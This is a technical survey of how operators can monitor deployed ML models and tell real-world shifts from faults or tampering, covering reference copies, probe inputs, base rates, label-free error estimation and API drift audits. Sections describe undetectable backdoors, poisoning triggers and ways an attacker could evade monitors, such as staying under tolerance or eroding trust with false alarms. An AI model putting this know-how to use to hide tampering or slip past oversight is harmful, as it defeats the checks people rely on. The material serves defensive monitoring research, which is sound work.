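An analyst who sees only the 40 escalations can't tell which of the last two columns describes the situation, and the two cases require opposite responses. If threats have increased, analysts should trust the system and call in more staff. If false alarms have increased, they should rely on it less, and acting on every alert could mean responding to an attack that isn't happening.

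The outputs do rule out some explanations. Better sensitivity alone could not double the rate, because even a system that caught every threat would escalate only 2.1% of reports. Solving the equation for π gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (escalation rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

At an escalation rate of 4%, the formula gives 3.3%, which is correct only if the sensitivity and the false-positive rate have not changed. Lewis and Torgerson note that the result can be negative, in which case the assumed values must be wrong. If the escalation rate fell to 0.8%, for example, a decline in threats could not fully explain the drop, because false positives alone should have kept the rate near 1.1%.

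An unchanged rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the number of real threats triples to 30 a day while the sensitivity drops from 90% to 30%. The system still escalates nine real threats and about 11 other reports, so the total stays at 20. But it now misses 21 threats a day instead of one, which is what an adversary preparing an attack would want.

Recording every score helps a little. If only the number of threats has changed, the new scores must be a mix of the old scores for threats and the old scores for other reports, in new proportions. An analyst who knows both sets of old scores can reject this explanation if no mix fits. A good fit is weaker evidence, because fabricated reports that closely copied real ones would fit just as well.

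Even an analyst who somehow learned that the false-positive rate had risen to 3.1% would not know why. The rate depends on the reports as well as the model, and Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy varies with the population. A military exercise might be producing harmless reports that look threatening, but a pipeline fault, a model change or a compromise could also raise the rate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

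Knowing whether the system is making more mistakes would be useful even without knowing why. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this too is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose an analyst has the model, knows everything about the old data including the correct answers, and knows the new inputs perfectly. The analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions about the shift determine p(y|x), the chance that a report which looks like x describes a real threat. Anyone who knew p(y|x) for every x could build the best possible predictor, so in general estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding that predictor.

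When the escalation rate doubles, the estimated number of real threats among the 40 escalated reports depends on what the analyst assumes has changed. Suppose the analyst knows only whether the system escalated each report. Under covariate shift, an escalated report is as likely to be real as before, so 45% of the 40, or 18, are real. Under label shift, threats become more common but look the same as before, and 29 are real. If the extra reports are a new kind of harmless message, only nine are real. Garg and colleagues construct a case with continuous data in which the inputs come from two bell curves and only the curves' weights change. Covariate shift and label shift then imply different error rates for every classifier, even though the inputs are identical.

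It follows that no estimation method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues propose a method that predicts accuracy from the share of answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold. In their experiments it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they say that it must fail on some shifts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) also found that label-free monitors miss concept drift when the inputs stay the same. In its test on 1.37 million loans, none of the four monitors' readings changed.

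Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume p(y|x) has stayed the same, which operators usually can't verify.

A wrong assumption can be worse than no estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Recorded listening can drop because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also drop because the software fails to match users to their listening records and enters zeros, in which case the customers haven't changed.

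They simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity) in three ways. Reweighting gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble those in the new data, on the assumption that the customers really have changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels, on the assumption that only the records have changed. The simplest method is to assume that the score has not changed.

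| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when it didn't. When both causes acted together, both methods did worse. So the operators need to know the cause before choosing a method to estimate the damage.

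### Checks that separate the causes

To find the cause, operators need information that the stream of outputs doesn't contain. One source is a frozen reference copy, a stored and trusted version of the model that runs on the same inputs as the live one. Let f₀ be the reference copy, f₁ the live model, p₀ the old mix of reports and p₁ the new one. The change in the escalation rate then splits exactly into two parts:

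change = Σ f₀(x) · [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] + Σ [f₁(x) − f₀(x)] · p₁(x)

The first sum is the part due to the inputs and the second is the part due to the model. For example, if the live model's escalation rate rises from 2% to 4% this week, and the reference copy escalates 2.5% of the same reports, then 0.5 points of the rise come from the inputs and 1.5 points from a change in the model. But the comparison doesn't show whether the inputs changed because the world changed, a feed was faulty or someone fabricated reports.

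Operators also can't freeze a copy of a model that they reach only through a supplier's service. They can instead send the live system a fixed set of test cases, called probe inputs, at intervals. Because the probes stay the same, different answers suggest a change in the model or the software around it. If the system is a language model that picks its words at random, operators have to repeat each probe and compare how often each answer comes up. The number of probes they need depends on the share of inputs that the change affects. If a change alters the answers to a share q of reports, the chance that n randomly chosen probes all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that it alters the answer to at least one of 150 probes is 95% if it affects 2% of reports, but 0.015% if it affects one report in a million.

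An integrity check compares the model's files with a record of what they should be. The operators compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The check needs to cover the instructions, the settings and the cut-off as well as the weights. Both tampering and ordinary updates change the hash, so the operators have to check any mismatch against the record of authorised releases.

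Pipeline faults also leave traces. Leest and colleagues recommend recording whether each match between data tables succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the software prepared them. A jump in the share of failed matches on the day the escalation rate doubled would be strong evidence of a pipeline fault, though a log covers only the steps someone thought to record. A fault in a step after the model is easier to find, because one can compare the number of escalations the model produced with the number the analysts received.

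These checks reveal little about the world, so operators also need a second source of evidence, such as an independent sensor or a model trained on different data. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 reports, both with the sensitivity and false-positive rate given above, and make errors independently. At the baseline, each escalates 20 reports, and both escalate about eight of the same ones. If threats grow to 3.3% of reports, each escalates 40, with 27 in common. But if only the first model's false-positive rate rises, it escalates 40 while the second still escalates 20, and the overlap remains about eight.

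With enough sources, operators can estimate the prevalence and each source's error rates even if no source is reliable. Lewis and Torgerson explain the rules for when this is possible, which Hui and Walter derived for medical tests, by counting unknowns. Three independent tests on one population have seven unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates per test) and seven independent counts of the possible result patterns. Two tests on two populations have six of each. Two models on a single stream aren't enough, because they give three counts for five unknowns. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, reach the same conclusion for human annotators. They also show that with a fixed set of annotators, collecting more cases or taking a majority vote doesn't generally remove the bias.

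For the report-screening system, the two populations could be two regions with different threat levels. The baseline week and the current week would be unsuitable, because the method assumes that each model's error rates are the same in both populations, and the question is whether those rates changed between the two weeks. Lewis and Torgerson also warn that the method can perform very badly when the populations have similar prevalences.

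The assumption of independent mistakes is the weak point. If both models were trained on the same data, both may misclassify a new kind of harmless report as a threat, and the analysts will see the same pattern that a rise in threats would produce. Solozobov lists this as the blind spot of comparing models, because they can all degrade in the same way. Fabricated reports would also mislead every model that reads them. Lewis and Torgerson consider independence credible only for tests with a different biological basis, and by analogy a radar and an infrared satellite make a better pair than two models reading the same text. During the false missile warnings of 1980, US officers could check the displays against the sensors themselves, which showed no attack.

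The most direct check is to find out the correct answers for a few cases. If threats have grown, about 73% of escalated reports are real, and if false alarms have grown, about 22% are. An analyst could investigate ten escalated reports chosen at random and conclude that threats have grown if at least five are real. This rule gives the wrong answer about 3% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, so a day's work may settle the matter if the truth is available that quickly. The analyst should sample some unescalated reports as well. In the example where the system misses 21 threats a day, a random sample of 100 unescalated reports has an 88% chance of containing at least one. (At the baseline the chance is 10%, so a single find is a reason to sample more.)

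| Check | Result and likely cause | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference copy on live inputs | Answers differ: model change. Both show the same rise: the inputs have changed | The copy was compromised from the start |
| Probe inputs | Answers change: model change, or a fault in the software around the model | A backdoor whose trigger no probe contains |
| Hash of weights, instructions and settings | Mismatch with a release on record: update. Mismatch without one: mistake or tampering | Tampering before the first hash, or an intruder who can replace the stored hash |
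| Pipeline records | Failed matches, old data or duplicated messages: pipeline fault | Faults in steps that nobody records |
| Independent sensor or second model | It rises too: environment change. It doesn't: fault, false data or model change | Shared errors, or falsified sensor data that reach both |
| Small sample of checked labels | Most escalations are real: environment change. Few are: more false alarms, for whatever reason | Answers come too late, or only escalated cases are checked |

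Most of these results narrow the list of causes but leave more than one, so operators have to combine them. If the reference copy shows the same rise as the live model, the pipeline records are clean and an independent sensor shows nothing unusual, then someone may be feeding the system false data, or its own sensor may be faulty. Inspecting the sensor would be the natural next step. The speed of a change, which official guidance uses as a clue, is weaker evidence than any of these checks, because an authorised update can cause an abrupt change and an intruder can alter the system gradually.

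### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

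The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, a separate component sets the answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly like the original. To find a single input where the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The construction hides the backdoor from people who test the model by sending it inputs, but someone who examined the weights might notice the component that verifies signatures, since the construction does not disguise it.

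The second backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues construct stays hidden even under a full inspection of the weights and training data, but they prove this only for two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The company follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To detect the tampering, an inspector would have to solve problems that experts believe are infeasible (certain lattice problems for the first kind of network, the planted clique problem for the second). They call this a proof of concept. It is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive the extensive training that large networks normally go through after starting from random numbers. The signature backdoor, by contrast, can be built to survive any amount of further training by gradient descent, the standard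 method.

Both results concern a buyer who gets the model from the attacker and has never had a clean version. Most checks on the model are useless to that buyer, because no practical set of probes will contain the trigger, a hash recorded on delivery will keep matching, and a frozen copy will have the same backdoor. If an operator had a clean model before an intruder replaced it, the original hash will no longer match, and the reference copy's outputs will differ from the live model's whenever the intruder uses the trigger, so the operator doesn't have to guess the trigger. The theorems also don't rule out an output monitor detecting a change in the rate if the attacker uses the trigger often.

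Backdoors that enter a model only through poisoned training examples are less secure for the attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who label some examples according to a secret rule, so that the model learns which inputs are triggers. The backdoor works only if the model can learn the rule from those examples, so a defender can learn it too by running the same training on as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

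The result assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already has representative examples of triggers, which might come from an investigation after an attack. It therefore doesn't help find the first trigger. It also doesn't cover tampering with the weights or with the randomness of training, so it doesn't contradict the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to make several copies of each input, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers, which can mask the effect of a slight alteration. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, and too much noise makes the model useless for ordinary inputs.

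### When compromise is rare

Even a good check for compromise gives mostly false positives if compromise is rare. Suppose that one alarm in 200 comes from a compromise, and that the operators have a check with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 20,000 alarms, 100 come from a compromise and the check is positive for 80 of them. It is also positive for 995 of the other 19,900. The probability of compromise after a positive result is therefore

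80 / (80 + 995) ≈ 7%

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this kind of argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson assumed a small network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Even if the software catches every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% are real at a rate of one in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

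Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system, partly because of how people react to false alarms. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but research on power stations and other industrial plants suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it flags 64 of the 80 compromises that the first check flagged and about 50 of the 995 false positives. When both checks are positive, the probability of compromise is therefore 64/114, or about 56%. However, requiring both to be positive misses 36 of the 100 compromises.

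The two checks must again be independent. If both react to unusual wording in the model's answers, a harmless update that changes its style could set off both. If the second check is positive for half of the first one's false positives instead of 5%, two positive results raise the probability of compromise to only about 11%. It would be better to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a hash comparison and an independent sensor.

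Even a check that detects every change to the model cannot distinguish tampering from updates or mistakes. Suppose that 40 of every 200 alarms come from changes to the model, 39 of them updates or mistakes and one tampering. A hash comparison that never errs will identify all 40, but the probability of tampering after a mismatch is still only 2.5%. To raise it further, the operators have to rule out the innocent changes, so good release records may help more than a more sensitive test.

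The figure of one in 200 is itself uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of alarms due to compromise | After one positive check | After two independent positive checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 56% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 93% |

Most organisations have probably confirmed too few compromises to know which row applies to them. Past records may also be a poor guide, because they omit undetected compromises and attackers choose when to act. In a military crisis, an adversary has more reason to interfere with a warning system, so compromise could account for a larger share of alarms than in peacetime. But real threats would probably increase as well, which could lower that share.

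## Experiments with changed data: telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Researchers can test a monitor by altering the data a working model receives without changing the model itself. They know when the change began and, because they have the correct answers, how many more mistakes the model makes afterwards. Operators of a deployed system seldom know either.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of this kind, altered the inputs or the mix of correct answers in several datasets, varying the size of the change and the share of cases affected. The best detector ran the old and new data through a previously trained classifier and applied a statistical test to its outputs instead of the raw inputs. This result favours output monitoring, since a model's outputs are much shorter than its inputs and operators already have them.

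Detecting every change isn't much use if most changes are harmless. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the results mattered in operation. Later experiments have therefore concentrated on harmful shifts, which push a system's errors beyond a stated tolerance. Other shifts can still be worth detecting. If threats become more common, for example, analysts want to know whether or not the error rate has changed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies changes in the share of each class and gives two reasons to detect them: they affect the classifier's performance, and they often reflect an interesting change in the world.

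### Predicting errors without labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a way to track a model's error rate while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it needs the correct answer for every case. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does without those answers by using a second model to predict, from each input, how wrong the first model will be.

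The second model can be inaccurate as long as it usually ranks the first model's large errors above its small ones. The operators use old labelled data to choose two cut-offs. One defines a large error, and the other is the predicted error above which the method flags a case. They look for the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags. In use, the method measures the share of cases it flags, subtracts the share it flagged wrongly in the old data, and allows for chance. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the share it flagged correctly in the old data by more than the tolerance.

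For example, the second model might flag 10% of reports in the baseline period, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 15%, the method subtracts the 2% and estimates that correct flags have risen from 8% to 13%, before allowing for chance. This estimate is right only if wrong flags have not become more common. If the extra 5% are reports that look difficult but that the first model handles well, the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption about wrong flags held about half the time in their own experiments. When it failed, wrong flags had often grown by less than one percentage point.

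They add that a two-class model with accurate probabilities may not need a second model. The operators could instead count how many of its predicted probabilities are close to 0.5.

One of their experiments used a network that classified photographs of celebrities and did badly on blond men. After about 5,000 photographs, the researchers began to include many more of blond men. A simpler version of the method, which averaged the predicted errors, raised the alarm much later than the same test using true errors. Counting flagged cases instead nearly eliminated this delay, even though the second model explained only 35% of the variation in the errors.

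A larger test used data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The researchers removed part of the training data so that the first model would do badly on some group, then gradually brought that group back, creating 7,273 shifts. Counting flagged cases caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But the two versions define harm differently. Based on the true errors, 2,971 of the shifts were harmful by the share of large errors and only 1,218 by the average error. So operators have to decide which kind of error matters to them before they can call a shift harmless.

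The method did less well on naturally occurring differences. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data from each US state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states over five years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The shift began at case 3,300, and the alarm came 427 cases later on average, though this average presumably leaves out the shifts it missed. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

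The method of Amoukou and colleagues misses many harmful shifts partly because it keeps false alarms rare. Detectron, an earlier method, trains a new classifier to agree with the live model on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the new classifier can disagree easily, the live model's answers may be unreliable. With 2,000 cases of health data, Detectron caught 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The method of Amoukou and colleagues caught 40%, and 2% of its alarms were false. When Amoukou and colleagues gave Detectron 1,000 cases that contained no shift, it raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs. Detectron might do better in a test that its own developers designed, since it is meant for complete batches of data.

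Like other label-free methods, error prediction can't detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same, because the second model then predicts the same errors as before.

### Correcting guesses with a few true labels

Zhang and colleagues, whose method compares the average error rate in service with a fixed baseline, combine a few true labels with many guessed ones. A second model guesses the correct answer for each unlabelled case. The true labels then show how far the guesses distort the error rate:

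estimated error rate = error rate by the guesses, on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by the guesses), both on labelled cases

If the live model disagrees with the guessed labels on 12% of unlabelled cases, for example, the uncorrected estimate of its error rate is 12%. If it disagrees with the guesses on 11% of the labelled cases but is wrong on 14% of them, the guesses understate its error rate by three points, and the corrected estimate is 15%. The method can also give the guesses less weight, depending on how well they have matched the true labels so far.

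Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by gradually adding noise to the images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate crossed the tolerance at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A label-free method didn't raise an alarm before the test ended. In a second experiment, a small language model answered questions, and the researchers introduced harder ones from step 200. The error rate crossed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarms came at about 500 with the guesses and 530 without them. The guesses gave a useful but modest improvement, cutting the detection delay by a fifth in the first experiment and by about an eighth in the second.

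The benefit depends on the quality of the guesses. In the language-model experiment, the alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses and at step 509 when a much smaller model did. Bad guesses don't bias the estimate, because the true labels correct it, but they can make the method slower to raise an alarm than if it ignored the unlabelled cases. Including guesses widens the range of values the estimate can take, so its bounds must be wider unless the guesses reduce the noise enough to compensate.

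These experiments mostly allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. That is high when an alarm might lead people to withdraw the system, but a stricter limit would delay every alarm.

The correction also requires the labelled cases to come from the same mix as the unlabelled ones. Checking only escalated reports would break this condition. Labels that arrive a month late cause a similar problem, because the correction to this month's guesses is then based on last month's mistakes.

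### Allowing for a changed mix of cases

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to avoid unnecessary alarms, assuming that a correct label arrives for every case. In their example, a hospital model predicts patients' risk of sepsis. If the patients become younger, a conformal test martingale, which grows when new cases look stranger than old ones, can raise an alarm. But the model was trained on many young adults and predicts their risk well, so the alarm is unnecessary.

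Their method runs two of these martingales. One tracks only the inputs, while the other tracks the model's errors and is the only one that raises the alarm. When the first detects a shift, the second starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so it compares the new errors with those that the old record would predict for the current mix of patients.

Prinster and colleagues tested whether a weighted martingale could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. In data from a survey of medical spending, they changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals contained the true value at least as often as before, so the shift was harmless. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one didn't. In tests with photographs, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when fewer than half were slightly brightened, but both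 did when 70% were severely brightened.

To measure detection delay, they changed the relation between inputs and correct answers. They compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's, which in this test tracked how often the true value fell outside the prediction interval.

| Average detection delay, in cases | Weighted martingale | Tracking interval failures |
|---|---|---|
| **At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm** | | |
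| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |
| **False-alarm interval of at least 20,000 cases** | | |
| Medical spending | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 143 | 193 |

Under the first requirement, the weighted martingale was three to five times as fast as the other method. Under the second, which suits a system that runs for years, most of that advantage disappeared, and on the bicycle data the two methods were equally fast. Weighting avoids unnecessary alarms but doesn't increase speed, since ordinary martingales were about as fast.

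Comparing the two martingales can also suggest the cause of a change. If only the one that tracks errors raises an alarm, the inputs are probably the same as before, but their relation to the correct answers has changed. If both detect a change, Prinster and colleagues infer that the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for weighting to help. That inference can be wrong when the inputs and their relation to the correct answers change at the same time. For example, if the patients become somewhat older while a new strain of bacteria makes sepsis more likely at every age, both martingales could detect a change, and the operators would wrongly blame the patients' age.

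A bigger difference between this method and the others is what counts as harm. The report-screening system might get 5% of reports from ordinary sources wrong and 20% from difficult ones. If difficult sources grow from a tenth of all reports to half, its overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. The method of Zhang and colleagues is designed to detect such a rise if the tolerance is less than six points. The weighted martingale should not raise an alarm, because the error rate for each kind of report still matches the old record. Retraining might not help, so the lack of an alarm could be reasonable, but analysts would surely want to know about the rise in errors.

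The guarantee against false alarms allows a shift to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later version of the paper after finding a counterexample, and they report that it doesn't affect their experiments.

### Separating real changes from faulty records

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both a population change and a pipeline fault on old data whose correct answers are known. This is meant to avoid assuming a single cause when estimating accuracy.

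For instance, if the pipeline's records show that a customer's age is missing 60% of the time, the operators delete ages from the old data until 60% are missing, and fill the gaps the way the live system does. Next, they give more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, comparing them only on variables the fault has not affected. They then run the model on this altered data and count its mistakes. They can repeat the test with the fault repaired to estimate how many mistakes a repair would prevent.

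The researchers tested six kinds of fault on real datasets whose populations already differed. The faults included old data, changed category codes and failed matches between tables. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points, when the faults caused missing data.

| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Streaming subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
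| Assume no change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Reweighting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Reproduce both changes | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate in two of the three columns, but for loan defaults, assuming that nothing had changed was still better. In these tests, the researchers also gave the method information about which faults they had introduced. In a separate test with four faults at once, the estimates got worse as the researchers specified fewer of them. Leest and colleagues did not test what happens when operators identify the wrong fault.

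They also tracked the subscription model over 12 weeks of data containing five faults they had introduced. In week 6, a failed match affected many customers, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting the payment codes would have helped the most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a fault is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

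The method missed the sharp decline in week 8, which was already in the data before the researchers added any faults. The share of customers who left nearly doubled at the same time. The cause of the decline is unknown. This one week is only an anecdote, but it shows that a method can reproduce known faults well and still miss a change that nobody has identified.

### Window size and delay

Methods that test data in batches cannot run until a batch is full. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three free software tools that could monitor a model on a drone. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and then switched to another. On the harder of two such switches, one network's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points and another's by seven, so the harm depended on the model as well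 as the data.

Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compare windows of images with a reference set. Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved as the windows grew. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected most shifts even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few until the windows were larger. The ranking of the tests also varied with the network and the new collection, so results from one set-up may not hold in another.

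The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scores each image separately, usually in less than a millisecond. Its methods scored an image from the new collection as more unusual than a familiar one only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was between 83% and 88%, which is far too high to act on the score of a single image.

The researchers measured computing time but not the time it takes to collect a window, which depends on the application. Collection can easily take longer than computing. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest window and 64 to fill the largest. At 1,000 reports a day, the report-screening system would need about an hour and a half to collect 64.

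In practice, the delay would often be even longer, because the first window after a change usually includes some old images, while every window in the comparison contained only images from the new collection. The main results also don't report how often each test flagged unchanged windows, so it is unclear whether a test that detects shifts in small windows is sensitive or just raises too many false alarms.

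### What simulated shifts leave out

Calculating a detection delay requires knowing when the shift began, and in most of these experiments the researchers set that time themselves. In practice, an adversary's tactics or a hospital's patients may change over months, so nobody can say afterwards which day the change began. The researchers also start with a baseline they know is clean, whereas operators can rarely be sure of theirs.

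Real changes also come mixed together, so a monitor that performs well when one thing changes may be useless on data that is always changing. Two collections of aerial photographs can differ in place, season and camera at once, and Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these differences. Solozobov added artificial shifts to 11 years of loan records that already contained real drift. The individual measurements still revealed the added changes in the inputs. But in later periods the real drift alone had pushed the combined severity score to its maximum, so an artificial shift couldn't raise it.

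Researchers can only simulate changes they have thought of, which may make a method look better than it is. In the experiment with the celebrity photographs, the second model learned from a random sample of the whole collection, so it had probably seen labelled photographs of blond men before such photographs became common. The worst case for an analyst may be a kind of decoy that appears in no labelled data, and this experiment can't show how the method would handle it.

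None of these experiments included an opponent who knew about the monitor. Amoukou and colleagues argue that false alarms would increase substantially only if a shift targeted cases that look difficult but that the model gets right. This rarely happens by chance, but an attacker could cause it by sending odd but harmless reports until the operators stopped believing the alarms. An attacker could also hide damage by sending reports that the first model gets wrong but the second rates as easy.

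An attacker could also stay within the tolerance. If the operators accept a rise of two percentage points in the error rate, an attacker who causes 15 extra mistakes in every 1,000 reports can continue for years without triggering even a perfect monitor. That tolerance might be sensible for random mistakes, but an attacker would choose the 15 reports that matter most.

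## Experiments with changed or poisoned models

If a model's answers change while its inputs stay the same, a change in the world can't be the cause. Some researchers have used this to audit commercial language models by sending them fixed questions and testing whether the answers still match earlier ones. Others plant hidden behaviour in their own models and measure how well a detector finds it.

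### The same questions three months later

Most companies sell access to a language model through an API, an online connection that takes text and returns an answer. Customers never see the model, and the supplier can replace it without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

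Critics disputed whether such figures measured the models' ability or only the form of their answers. If a test contains as many primes as composites, a model that calls every number composite will score 50% regardless of its mathematical ability, so a fall to 51% could reflect a new default answer. Similarly, if a test runs each reply as a program, a stray line of formatting makes correct code fail. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute many of the changes to GPT-4 becoming worse at following users' instructions. The distinction hardly matters to a customer whose software breaks on the new format, but it does matter to anyone who wants to conclude from a lower score that the model has become less capable.

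*ChatLog* (2023), a record of ChatGPT's answers to fixed tasks, shows scores changing in steps. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, then changed notably again between June and July. *ChatLog* infers from these steps that OpenAI had installed new versions, which is plausible but not based on any release record.

Comparisons like these need to allow for the randomness in a language model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. But neither they nor the later drift studies it reviews state their resolution, the smallest change they could reliably detect. One of those studies, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same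 API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed within two months.

A test with low resolution can easily miss a small change in a model, so finding no change is weak evidence that none occurred. As a rough example, suppose an auditor asks 500 questions twice and an unchanged model answers 7% of them differently the second time. That is 35 changed answers on average, and chance alone produces 45 or more about 5% of the time. If an update raises the average from 35 to 40, an auditor who raises the alarm at 45 will detect it only about 23% of the time.

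### Comparing whole distributions of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two services give the same answers with the same probabilities. An auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the live service, then compares the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy. This measure is larger when answers resemble others in their own set more than they resemble answers in the other set. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word).

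The main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia by up to 50 tokens. The test compared 250 answers from the original model with 250 from the changed one, an average of ten per prompt from each. The changes were ones that a supplier might make quietly, such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which adjusts word choices so that the text can be recognised later. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected the typical change in about three quarters of attempts. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, from 32 bits per weight to 16.

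The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After 42 training steps, its power was above 50%, even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. So an auditor may not need to guess what a supplier has changed to choose useful prompts. In a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, Gao and colleagues could tell different models apart every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where the power was about 75%.

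In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model offered by a particular company, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had published. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so chance would account for less than one of these. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. An audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no company received the results before publication.)

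A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. As with changes in the data, an auditor who finds a difference still has to check whether it does harm.

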